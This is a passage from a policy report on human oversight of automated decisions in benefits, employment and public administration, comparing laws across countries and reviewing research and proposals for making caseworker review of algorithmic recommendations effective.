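California nevertheless passed such a law nine months after the order. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier version, SB 7, in 2025, according to Crowell's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026). He signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. The law concerns employees, not benefit claimants, but it covers public employers, including the state, cities and school districts. It distinguishes two degrees of reliance on a machine.

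The text reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) bans employers from relying *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies *primarily* on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person cannot do so, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. An employer that relied primarily on the system must also tell the employee so in writing and, if she asks, describe the data about her.

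Suppose a city's software gives a bus driver a poor safety score. The city cannot dismiss him on the score alone. It can dismiss him mainly because of the score if a manager reads his file, interviews witnesses and finds that both support the score. If the main reason is two written warnings and the score is only a minor one, the city does not have to corroborate the score or tell him about it.

Employers will therefore want to describe their reliance as minor, and the statute does not define "primarily". It partly addresses this problem by shifting the burden of proof. Once an employee shows that the employer used a system, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the output or that it followed the rules. Because of a drafting slip, however, this provision refers to "a disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the main duties refer to discipline and termination.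 An employer might argue that the burden does not shift in an ordinary dismissal.

The corroboration can also be circular, because the reviewer may use the same data that the system used. If a faulty sensor recorded the driver braking hard when he did not, the manager could find hard braking in the sensor's records and confirm the score. Witnesses or the driver's own account would be a better check, but the law only lists sources that employers may use and does not expressly require them to hear from the employee.

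SB 947 takes effect on 1 July 2027 and carries a civil penalty of $500 per violation. A union can waive it in a collective agreement that provides its own protection from algorithmic management. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026) described SB 947 as the first such law in the country.

### Australia, South Korea, Brazil and China

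Australia's Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government and a body to monitor them. The government accepted this in 2023 and began consulting on a framework in late 2024. Under a narrower reform that takes effect on 10 December 2026, agencies and many private organisations must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make, or substantially help to make, using personal information. This will help researchers and journalists more than claimants, who seldom read a privacy policy before applying for benefits.

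Another Australian reform requires the Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in October 2024, to publish decisions that reach a significant conclusion of law. If this duty had existed in 2017, the rulings against income averaging, which the department was able to ignore, would have been public. Social security law still allows a computer to make decisions and treats them as the responsible official's own.

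South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. It treats certain uses of AI as high-impact, including public bodies' decisions on eligibility for public services. Suppliers of high-impact AI, or of services that use it, must arrange for people to manage and supervise it and must explain its results as far as technically feasible. These duties can apply to public bodies, but an agency that only uses software it has bought may count as a customer, which would leave the duties with the vendor.

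South Korean data protection law lets people refuse a fully automated decision or ask for an explanation. These rights do not cover automatic decisions by administrative agencies, which another statute permits if legislation authorises them and they involve no discretion. Someone automatically refused benefits would therefore have fewer rights under the data protection law than someone automatically refused a loan.

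Brazil gives people the right to request a review of a solely automated decision that affects their interests. The original 2018 law required a natural person to carry out the review. The government removed that requirement, and when Congress tried to restore a version of it in 2019, President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the change. A second computer program could therefore carry out the review. This might correct a random fault, but a program with the same data and rules would repeat any error they caused. In December 2024, Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill that would add a right to human review for high-risk systems.

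China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects them, and refuse a decision made only by automated means. The law applies to state bodies as well as companies, but it does not specify what a human must do after someone refuses such a decision. A stricter rule for penalties based on recordings from automatic equipment, such as traffic cameras, requires officials to examine the recordings before using them as evidence.

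### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The signatories include the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, before it can enter into force.

Countries that ratify the treaty must ensure that public authorities' AI is consistent with human rights and provide for oversight suited to the context and the risk. People must be able to get enough information to contest decisions that an AI system made or "substantially informed", which includes decisions by a caseworker who relies heavily on a score. But the treaty binds governments, which choose how to carry it out, so a claimant would usually need a national law to rely on it against a benefits office.

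### The rules side by side

The table covers the duties most relevant to human oversight. Several countries also have general rights of appeal, which it leaves out.

| Regime | What triggers the duty | Who bears it | Are advisory systems covered? | What the person must be able to do | Must anyone show that oversight works? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with a legal or similar effect | Organisation that decides | If the decision draws strongly on the output | Consider the case and change the result | No |
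| EU: AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk use | Provider and deployer | Yes, if they materially influence decisions | Understand, interpret, override and stop the system | No explicit duty |
| UK: Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Organisation that decides | No, if a person is meaningfully involved | Intervene when the claimant asks | No |
| Canada: directive | System that makes or supports an administrative decision | Federal department | Yes | Take the final decision at Levels III and IV | No, but the department must monitor the system's results |
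| US: M-25-21 | AI output as a principal basis for a significant decision | Federal agency | Yes, if a principal basis | Provide "suitable" oversight, and review on appeal when appropriate | Partly: periodic assessment of operators |
| US: *Loomis* | COMPAS score at sentencing in Wisconsin | Judge | Yes | Give independent reasons | No |
| California: SB 947, from July 2027 | Automated system used for discipline or dismissal | Employer | Yes, if the main basis | Corroborate the output or discard it | No |
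| Australia: privacy law, from 10 December 2026 | Program that makes or substantially helps make a significant decision | Agencies and many companies | Yes | Nothing: the duty is to disclose | No |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | High-impact AI | Suppliers of AI and of services that use it | Yes | Manage and supervise the system | No |
| Brazil: data protection law | Solely automated decision that affects someone's interests | Organisation that decides | No | Nothing: the reviewer need not be a person | No |
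| China: data protection law | Solely automated decision with a significant effect | Organisation that decides | Not by the right to refuse | Not specified | No |
| Council of Europe: convention | AI that may affect human rights | Governments that ratify | Yes, if they substantially inform decisions | Left to each country | No |

### The same applicant under each law

In the earlier example, a woman's benefit claim gets a high risk score because the software cannot confirm her address. A caseworker reads her file, gives the score a lot of weight and wrongly refuses her claim.

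In Brazil and China, the applicant probably has no special rights, because the caseworker's involvement means the decision was not solely automated. The same is true in the UK if that involvement was meaningful. In Canada, a federal department would have to warn her that a system assisted the decision and explain the refusal, but she could not enforce those duties directly. In the EU, she will have a right to learn what part the score played if the system is high-risk. In Australia, she would learn only that the agency uses computer programs for decisions of this kind.

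Now suppose the computer refuses her without any caseworker. She could request a review in Brazil, reject the decision in China, or ask for a person to intervene in the UK. In Canada the refusal would be a breach at Level III but allowed at Level II, so her access to a human decision could depend on a few points in a questionnaire that the department filled in itself. In South Korea she would have no right to refuse the automated decision if the law authorised the agency to automate it.

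In the United States, the caseworker's involvement makes less difference. If a state agency runs the benefit, M-25-21 does not apply with or without a caseworker, and the claimant would rely on a hearing. There she could explain that she left a violent partner and is staying with a friend, information that the software did not have and the caseworker may not have asked for. An Australian tribunal can also reconsider her claim from the start and replace the decision. When a single claim is wrongly refused, such an appeal may help more than a review by an official who has already seen the score, but only if the claimant hears about the decision in time to appeal. Many of the people whom Michigan accused did not.

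## What makes human oversight work better?

The caseworker who wrongly refused the woman staying at a friend's flat may have had little chance of getting the decision right. Perhaps her manager reversed most overrides, or the letter explaining the move was in a file she could not open. It may have been her ninetieth claim of the day, or she may have had a savings target to meet. Each of these problems needs a different remedy.

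Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions for effective oversight. Causal power is the ability to change the outcome. Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and decide what to do about it. Self-control is the ability to pay attention and carry out a decision, and fitting intentions means wanting to prevent harm. An overseer needs all four, so better training won't make oversight effective if a manager forbids overrides. In this account, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for the outcome, so an agency that withholds one of them has a weak case for blaming the overseer.

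The conditions affect each other. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants in an experiment involving a drone crash also felt less knowledgeable when they had no meaningful choice. The EDPS adopts the list but replaces self-control with the "agency" to override, which is close to causal power. The original list is more useful because a tired caseworker with every formal power can still miss a mistake.

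Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or attention is enough. Their conditions therefore help an agency find what is wrong with its oversight, but not judge whether a remedy has worked. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) provides a stricter test for that, under which oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

### Deciding before the advice appears

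One way to protect reviewers' own judgment is to make them think before they can accept the computer's answer. Psychologists call such steps cognitive forcing, and doctors already use some, including checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestions with 199 online volunteers. The volunteers had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in pictured meals. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75 percent of the time. Some volunteers had to answer before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and others had to click a button to get it.

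| Volunteers who identified the right ingredient | When the AI was wrong | On all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| AI with an immediate explanation | 8% | 56% |
| AI with cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing reduced the share of volunteers who copied its choice of ingredient from 64 to 48 percent, but it hardly changed their overall accuracy. The averages imply that in every 100 questions, forcing led to about five more right answers where the AI was wrong and about four fewer where it was right. Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 75 percent. The volunteers also tended to give lower ratings to the versions that best kept them from copying the AI's mistakes.

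Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. They worked especially badly for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, a group that also benefited less in the experiment with meals. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that making users pause to consider the advice improved accuracy when their trust in the AI was high, which suggests using such pauses selectively.

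The timing of AI advice seems to matter in legal judgments too. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked participants to judge defendants in a simulated court. Wrong advice from an AI affected them more when it came before their own judgment than after it.

Committing to an answer first may also make people defend their own mistakes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants commit first but treats the effect as an open question. A field experiment in the Swiss canton of Fribourg shows that officials can work this way. There, 86 employment caseworkers predicted how long each jobseeker would be out of work, then saw an algorithm's forecast in a randomly chosen half of 3,183 cases. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, report that the caseworkers learned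 from the forecasts. But the caseworkers recorded their own predictions in both halves, so the experiment does not show whether doing so improved their judgment.

### Explanations that people can check

People often treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, when the explanation should help them spot bad reasoning. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, cites an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Explanations can also mislead professionals. EDPS describes a study in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

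An explanation is more useful if it makes the advice easy to check. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking took less effort than doing the task unaided. If software shows only that a claimant's income is too high, a caseworker has to work out the income herself to check. If it also shows that it counted a £700 deposit on 3 May and opens the bank statement at that line, she can see within seconds that the money came from the claimant's sister.

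Such an explanation still covers only the facts the software used. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report on public benefits published by the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, therefore recommends giving staff the claimant's original information as well as the system's interpretation of it.

Directing people's attention to particular facts may be the most promising use of these tools. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills gave child protection workers access to an algorithm in randomly chosen cases. Child injuries fell by 29 percent, and the workers got better at examining the other information that the algorithm emphasised. This is unusually strong evidence from officials at work, although the study tested the whole tool rather than a particular kind of explanation.

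The EDPS also recommends showing how confident the system is. Buçinca and colleagues tested a version in which the AI stated its confidence whenever it was unsure, but volunteers did no better with it than with the explanation alone. A caseworker needs to know what to do with the number. For example, a team could agree beforehand to phone the claimant whenever confidence is below 80 percent. The teams in Douglas County had no such agreement about their risk scores.

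### Practice on known mistakes

Officials seldom learn which of their decisions were wrong, so years of experience may teach them little about when to trust the software. The EDPS recommends training them on examples of the system's failures, and cites research in which seeing failures during training reduced automation bias. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban admit that nobody yet knows what training is needed for staff who administer benefits.

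Airport security screeners continue their training on the job through Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fictional weapon into the X-ray image of a bag at unpredictable moments, then immediately tells the screener whether she caught it. The EDPS suggests similar tests for people who oversee algorithms, though it gives no figures for how much such tests improve detection.

A benefits office could test whether caseworkers catch errors by planting a file in which the software had counted one wage twice. It would have to use claims whose correct outcome experienced colleagues agree on, which rules out many of the cases that need discretion. It would also have to plant files with correct recommendations, because otherwise a caseworker who rejected every recommendation would get a perfect score. The tests would show only whether caseworkers catch the kinds of mistake the office planted.

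Feedback also affects whether people care about the work. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their corrections made any difference. The researchers changed the interface so that tutors could filter the conversations and share examples with each other. Both changes helped, but the tutors still doubted that their corrections mattered, and better software could not solve that while nobody told them what their corrections had changed. The study was small and did not test whether happier tutors caught more errors. Sterz and colleagues also warn that people in badly designed jobs may override a system to feel needed.

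### Which cases need a person?

An agency can give reviewers more time per file by sending them fewer files. In conformal prediction, a method that Sterz and colleagues describe, the model produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. The system acts on the answer if there is only one, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. In experiments on certain tasks, people chose more accurately from such a set than from all the options.

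The 95 percent is an average, so the method may fail much more often for an unusual group of claimants. A model can also give a wrong answer with high confidence because its data are out of date. An office therefore needs to review a random sample of the cases it does not send to staff. EDPS points out that sampling usually finds harm after it has happened and does nothing for people outside the sample. For benefits, it seems safer to automate only clear decisions to pay, where the law allows it, and leave every refusal to a person.

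Software may be worse than managers at assigning cases to staff. Peru's environmental enforcement agency randomly assigned analysts to receive their case lists from either their managers or an algorithm. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, found that the share of cases completed on time was 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm's lists than with the managers' lists. Suggesting a completion date for a case raised the on-time share by about 4 points. Cases finished on time are not necessarily decided accurately, but the result is a reason to keep using what managers know about their staff.

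Important cases may deserve a second reviewer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of earlier research, lists second opinions among the measures that helped people rely on AI appropriately in experiments. As with face matches under the AI Act, the two reviewers should decide separately, which doubles the staff time. An office that offsets this by halving each reviewer's time per case may gain nothing.

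### Time, paperwork and blame

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want agencies to add staff as caseloads grow and to stop rewarding speed. If an agency cannot review decisions in time, they suggest that it consider presuming the claimant eligible. The agency would then bear the cost of its own delay, which would give it a reason to hire enough reviewers. But this could harm claimants if the agency later finds they were ineligible and demands the money back, so the agency should promise in advance not to reclaim it.

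A minimum time per file is harder to enforce than it sounds, since a caseworker can leave a file open without working on it. Limiting the number of files she gets each day serves much the same purpose and gives her less reason to pretend she is still reviewing one.

The form a reviewer fills in also matters. In *SimClinician* (2025), a simulation for testing how psychologists work with AI, a clinician can confirm the AI's recommendation with one click but is asked for a short statement if she overrides it. The designers wanted to discourage impulsive changes, but Sterz and colleagues warn that extra paperwork can also deter justified ones.

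An agency can ask staff for the same short explanation whichever way they decide. Lumbroso proposes that people record what would have changed each important decision. A caseworker might write that she refused a claim because the claimant had £9,000 in savings, and that she would have approved it if the money had belonged to the claimant's mother. A colleague can check that reason, and the claimant knows what evidence to send. Lumbroso developed the idea for work delegated to AI agents and illustrates it mainly with his own projects, so its value in a benefits office is uncertain. Staff could also start pasting the same sentence into every record.

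Removing the extra paperwork for overrides will not help much if staff still expect punishment for a wrong one. EDPS recommends that after a failure, an organisation should investigate the system and its procedures before blaming the person overseeing it. A benefits office could promise not to discipline anyone who read the file and recorded an honest reason. In the blame model described earlier, removing the extra paperwork and halving the blame for a wrong override would lower the caseworker's threshold from 90 to about 67 percent.

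The Fribourg experiment shows how incentives can keep staff from using good information as intended. The canton wanted caseworkers to help people at risk of long-term unemployment, but the caseworkers put more effort into jobseekers who the algorithm predicted would find work quickly. Arni and Körtner suggest that a favourable forecast left caseworkers without an excuse if the person stayed unemployed, because a supervisor could no longer put the failure down to a difficult case. An agency that introduces forecasts may therefore also have to change how it evaluates staff.

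### Auditing agreement as well as disagreement

If managers check only overrides, they will never find the wrong recommendations that staff accepted. They should draw random samples of both overrides and accepted recommendations, and the auditor should decide each case before seeing what the caseworker did.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend investigating a sudden drop in overrides, which may mean that the software has improved or that staff have run out of time. They also want senior staff to fix the algorithm if caseworkers keep correcting the same fault, such as too few hours of home care for people with cerebral palsy, so that nobody has to rely on caseworkers catching it in every file.

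Auditors should judge the decision, not how much the caseworker relied on the machine. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), online participants classified images over 50 rounds with an AI's help. Concern about how others would see them reduced their use of the AI by 4.5 percentage points and their accuracy by 2.7 points. Officials who think an auditor values independence could likewise override good advice.

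Appeals can reveal mistakes that everyone in the office missed, but many claimants have no lawyer and cannot find out how the system reached its result. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban add that hearing officers often defer to the algorithm. In an easy appeal, claimants would submit new evidence by phone or online, and the person deciding the appeal would look at it before the score. The office should then tell the original caseworker the outcome, which would give her some of the feedback she doesn't get from daily work.

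### Tests on officials and tests on volunteers

Researchers have tested changes to the screen much more than changes to the workplace, partly because it is cheap to show different screens to online volunteers. The case for changing the workplace rests mainly on evidence about what weakens oversight, such as the lack of time in Polish employment offices. The table shows which condition each remedy mainly supports and who has tried it.

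| Remedy | Main condition | Officials at work | Volunteers or professionals in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding first, and other forcing | Knowledge | Swiss caseworkers did it, without a comparison group | Volunteers copied fewer wrong answers, with little overall gain |
| Explanations | Knowledge | No known trial | Help if checking is easy, but can increase reliance on wrong advice |
| Displays of confidence | Knowledge | No known trial | No clear gain over an explanation alone |
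| Training on failures | Knowledge | No known trial | Can reduce automation bias |
| Planted test cases | Self-control | Airports use them, but EDPS gives no figures | No known trial with benefit files |
| Second reviewer | Knowledge | No known trial | Some positive results |
| Sending only some cases to a person | Self-control | Peru's trial covered only who gets which case | More accurate choices on certain tasks |
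| Enough time per case | Self-control | No known trial | No direct test of a minimum |
| Equal paperwork | Power | No known trial | No known trial |
| Protection for honest overrides | Intentions | No known trial | No known trial |
| Audits and easy appeals | Intentions | No known trial | Worry about appearances can reduce accuracy |

### Redesigning a benefits review desk

The following example uses invented numbers. Five caseworkers spend a total of 150 hours a week reviewing 1,000 recommendations on housing benefit, or nine minutes per recommendation. In 600 cases the software finds a clear right to payment, and 12 of these recommendations are wrong. In the other 400 it recommends refusal or marks the case as uncertain, and 60 are wrong.

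The office stops reviewing the clear payments, except for a random sample of 50. Caseworkers still decide the other 400 claims. They also review 20 planted files, and a second caseworker separately decides 30 of the refusals. That makes 500 reviews a week, so each can now take 18 minutes.

A caseworker reads the claimant's documents and records a provisional decision before she sees the software's recommendation. The software then shows the facts behind its recommendation, with links to the documents. Whether she agrees or not, she fills in the same form, stating the main reason for her decision and what would have changed it. Her manager has no target for speed or savings, and every refusal letter explains how to appeal with new evidence.

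To test whether this helps, the agency compares the new desk with the old one, which a similar office has kept. Staff at each desk review 200 planted files, half with a wrong recommendation. Staff at the old desk correct 30 of the 100 wrong recommendations and wrongly change five of the 100 right ones, while staff at the new desk correct 55 and wrongly change four. If both groups performed as well on real claims as they did on the planted files, the weekly errors would be as follows.

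| Claims | Software alone | Old desk | New desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 clear payments | 12 | 38 | 13 |
| 400 refusals and doubtful claims | 60 | 59 | 41 |
| All 1,000 | 72 | 97 | 54 |

The old desk made matters worse, mostly by refusing about 29 people a week whom the software would rightly have paid. More than half of the improvement comes from leaving clear payments alone, and the rest from better reviews.

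The agency can't yet tell whether the 15 extra corrections are a net gain. With only 100 correct files in each office, a rise of nearly 5 percentage points in the share that staff wrongly change could go undetected. Among the 340 correct recommendations in the harder group, that would mean about 16 more errors, enough to cancel the extra corrections. With 500 correct files in each office, the undetected rise could be only about 1.6 points, or five errors. The agency could reach 500 sooner by adding real files from its audits once two experienced colleagues had agreed on the answers.

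Benk and Miller found that accuracy alone can hide a change in how readily staff intervene. An agency should therefore report separately how often staff correct the algorithm's errors and how often they replace its correct decisions with wrong ones.

| Measurement | Possible problem |
|---|---|
| Errors in the sample of clear payments | The software is confidently wrong about some claimants |
| Errors among audited agreements | Staff are approving recommendations without checking |
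| Overrides by nationality, age and sex | Staff are making exceptions for some groups only |
| Successful appeals, and the share of refused claimants who appeal | Few appeals may mean good decisions or a difficult process |
| Days from claim to payment | Longer reviews are leaving people without money |

Comparing only two offices is risky, because one may have better staff. An agency with 20 offices could choose ten at random to start using the new method first. It should avoid switching the same caseworker between the old and new methods from one file to the next. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* models how a judge may respond more to an algorithm the more often she sees its recommendations, so mixing the methods could change the behaviour the agency wants to measure.

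The comparison should also last well beyond the first few weeks. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied a large American county where, because of a technical limitation, child protection teams could see a risk score in the morning but not in the afternoon. The score had small effects on how teams handled low-risk reports, but these faded after the early months. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that benefits caseworkers in Los Angeles also tended to use a chatbot less over the course of a 14-week pilot. Staff at the review desk may also learn to recognise the planted files. If their scores on those files keep rising while audits of real claims find as many errors as before, the agency needs new planted files.

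## Should the law rely on individual overseers?

An agency can improve its caseworkers' reviews by giving them more time, better information and protection from blame. The law might still be wrong to treat those reviews as its main safeguard. Green argued in 2022 that it was, in four steps:

1. Policies ask people to catch an algorithm's errors, correct its biases and adapt its output to the individual.
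2. Most evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
3. An ineffective safeguard still reassures the public, so agencies can adopt faulty systems and blame front-line staff when something goes wrong.
4. Agencies should therefore have to justify a system and its human oversight with evidence, then win public approval before using it.

Green's example of blame-shifting is the arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the software blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green accepts that the detectives could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

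### Can people do the job?

Research since 2022 mostly supports Green's doubts about the typical reviewer. In Vaccaro and colleagues' review of experiments, adding a person usually made results worse when the AI was better than the person. Nine in ten of the mid-Atlantic bail judges did worse than their algorithm would have.

But the other tenth did better, and in Dane County the algorithm did not clearly beat the judges, however their errors were weighted. Allegheny County's call workers also resisted faulty scores. These results suggest that people can sometimes oversee algorithms. Still, an agency should not expect its reviewers to improve on a good algorithm until it has tested them, especially if they have no information that the algorithm lacks.

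In Grimon and Mills' child protection trial, an algorithmic tool helped the workers. Defenders of human oversight might also cite this result, but Green's argument is about whether workers can correct the tool. To test that, a trial would have to compare the workers' decisions with the algorithm's own.

Green called the limits of better training and design an open empirical question. His case for putting the burden of proof on agencies does not depend on every such improvement failing.

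### Does a human check make a bad system look acceptable?

There is less evidence for this, but in Sele and Chugunova's experiment, oversight did reassure people without reducing errors. In 2020 an Austrian court lifted the ban on the jobseeker algorithm, partly because advisers had the final say. Reassurance is also part of the purpose of the EU's AI Act, which aims to promote the use of trustworthy AI. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* asks whether human oversight is an effective remedy for AI's risks or a way to induce unwarranted trust.

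*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the phrase "human in the loop" to the environmental claims companies use to make their products look greener. A vendor can advertise human involvement without saying what the person sees, when she can intervene or whether her intervention changes anything.

Courts have become less willing to accept assurances of human oversight. Austria's highest administrative court set the 2020 judgment aside, and the Amsterdam appeal court examined the review behind the two signatures on Uber's deactivations. Green can reply that the Austrian ruling took three years and that somebody had to bring each case, so a weak check can protect a bad system for a long time before a judge examines it.

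The Dutch parliamentary inquiry showed that blame does not always fall on front-line staff. But *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) makes a good case for settling responsibility in advance. It points out that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the overseer's control, and warns against scapegoating the overseer. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes moving legal liability from the people who operate AI products to those outside the loop, which would give the organisations that create those products more reason to prevent harm.

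Green also argues that even perfect overseers would leave some systems unjust and might make them harder to oppose. No study of accuracy could refute this argument. If facial recognition is objectionable because it expands surveillance, it remains objectionable even when overseers catch every false match. Someone who thinks the police should use accurate facial recognition, however, will see the same oversight as an improvement.

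### Making the agency prove its case

Under Green's proposal, an agency would first ask whether using the algorithm is so harmful that the law should ban it. If not, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm. To count as trustworthy, an algorithm must pass rigorous, public tests of accuracy and fairness, with stricter standards when the stakes are higher.

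| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides mostly or entirely alone | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency would test them together before using the algorithm, ideally with members of the public first and then with practitioners. It would also plan how to monitor their joint work afterwards.

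The agency would then publish its justification and seek approval from the public or an elected body. For local governments, Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology. The departments must publish a report on the technology's uses and effects, and the council discusses the report at a public meeting. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests the American procedure for making regulations, in which an agency publishes a draft, invites comments and explains how it has responded to them.

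Requiring public approval goes well beyond Canada's questionnaire or the assessment in the EU's AI Act. But voters can reject a useful tool. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine learning system that was very good at locating defective water pipes. The people who then chose where to dig found defective pipes far less often. Publishing a comparison of the two methods beforehand might have changed residents' minds. Someone who values public control may also accept that it occasionally leads to a bad decision.

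Institutions can fail as well. Officials misled Australia's ombudsman about Robodebt, and officials could mislead a city council in the same way. Green demands evidence that human oversight works, yet there is little evidence that his procedure would work better. The best argument for it is that an agency would have to put its claims in writing before a system harms anyone, when outsiders can still challenge them. The procedure would also delay good systems, and some of the harm from that delay would fall on claimants.

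The legal scholar Johann Laux would keep individual overseers but add people who check their work. He distinguishes those who can influence a decision as it is made, such as caseworkers, from those who can only correct it later, such as auditors. Either group may lack competence or have bad incentives, so Laux would design both roles on the assumption that people will sometimes fail. Democracies already make this assumption when they limit terms of office or let courts review a minister's decisions.

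His six principles are justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limited powers for each institution, accountability that courts can enforce, and transparency. A benefits agency might apply them by rotating its overseers, having panels decide difficult cases, and publishing audit results.

Staff who feel distrusted may decide defensively, and an auditor may share a caseworker's blind spots. Laux's approach is more promising if the distrust is directed at the role instead of the person, and if auditors look at different evidence, such as patterns across many refusals.

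### Is anyone owed a human decision?

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the American law professor Aziz Huq (2020) finds no convincing basis for a general right to have a person decide one's case. Huq first argues that such a right is hard to define. People choose the data and design of every algorithm, so no decision is entirely free of human involvement. The right must therefore mean that a person exercises judgment after the algorithm has assessed the individual, and its supporters have to explain why that timing matters.

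Huq argues that accuracy does not justify a right to a human decision, because algorithms often make fewer prediction errors than people do. In his view, the law should respond to a poor tool by pressing for a better one. Secrecy is not a decisive difference either, since nobody can directly observe a caseworker's reasoning. A caseworker can answer questions, but engineers can change one fact at a time and see how the algorithm's output changes. Huq also doubts that scattered individuals could use such a right to counter the power of the state.

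Huq prefers a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". He means that the system must not rely on flawed data, must perform to the usual standards of the industry, and must respect due process, privacy and equality. This is broader than the statistical meaning, under which a score is calibrated if, for example, 30 percent of the people it rates at 30 percent risk have the predicted outcome.

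A case that Huq recounts shows the appeal of both a right to a human decision and a right to a well-calibrated system. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. Nobody found the mistake until one conscientious person looked into it. A right to a human decision might have helped Taylor sooner. A right to a well-calibrated system might have made the agency fix the check for everyone, whereas helping one applicant leaves the fault in place for the next. But Taylor needed a home, and she could hardly have collected the statistics to prove that the system was badly calibrated.

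*A Right to a Better Decision*, in The Regulatory Review, emphasises that Huq does not want machines to decide everything. He would exclude decisions that lack good data or a measurable outcome to predict, and those that call for moral judgment. He counts welfare decisions among the plausible uses. That is easier to accept for checking an income limit than for judging whether a claimant had a good reason to miss an appointment.

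Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends human judgment on a different ground, individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only a person can do this. Huq could answer that algorithms may use a lot of individual information and that people generalise too. But giving a model more details about a claimant only places her in a smaller category. If her situation is new, a caseworker can ask about it and decide that it matters, even though no earlier case suggested it would.

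Binns acknowledges that individual justice can conflict with consistency, and that applying human judgment unevenly creates its own inequality. If an office sends only doubtful claims to a caseworker, some people get individual attention and others do not. Missing that attention matters little to someone who is correctly paid, but a good deal to someone whose claim the software refuses with high confidence.

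Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that judging people involves moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle, and that people often review algorithmic output badly. Together, these claims support having a person make the decision from the start rather than check an algorithm's output.

*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) offers a position between Huq's and Binns's. Whether a decision-maker may apply a rule learned from data would depend on how closely the rule fits the individual, how uncertain it is and how much harm a mistake could do. An office might then let software delay a payment by a day on evidence too weak to justify stopping someone's whole income.

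### Predicting behaviour and punishing it

Huq discusses an example from the philosopher Martin Smith that helps distinguish fraud scores from fraud findings. A laptop's screen is blue 90% of the time. While its owner is out, he can reasonably bet that it is blue. A friend who walks past and sees a blue screen has a different kind of evidence, because she would normally have seen another colour if the screen had not been blue.

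Suppose a model calculates that 90 percent of claims like one woman's are fraudulent. That figure may justify checking her claim, but because it would be the same whether or not she had lied, a penalty based on it would not give her a reason to be honest. A forged payslip, by contrast, would be evidence about what she did.

Huq replies that the state, not the claimant, has the interest in deterring fraud, and that software could examine individual evidence too. His second point is stronger. An honest claimant who has to pay a penalty surely has a complaint of her own, but either a person or a computer could prevent that wrong by examining the payslip properly. The example therefore supports a right to a decision based on individual evidence more than a right to a human decision-maker.

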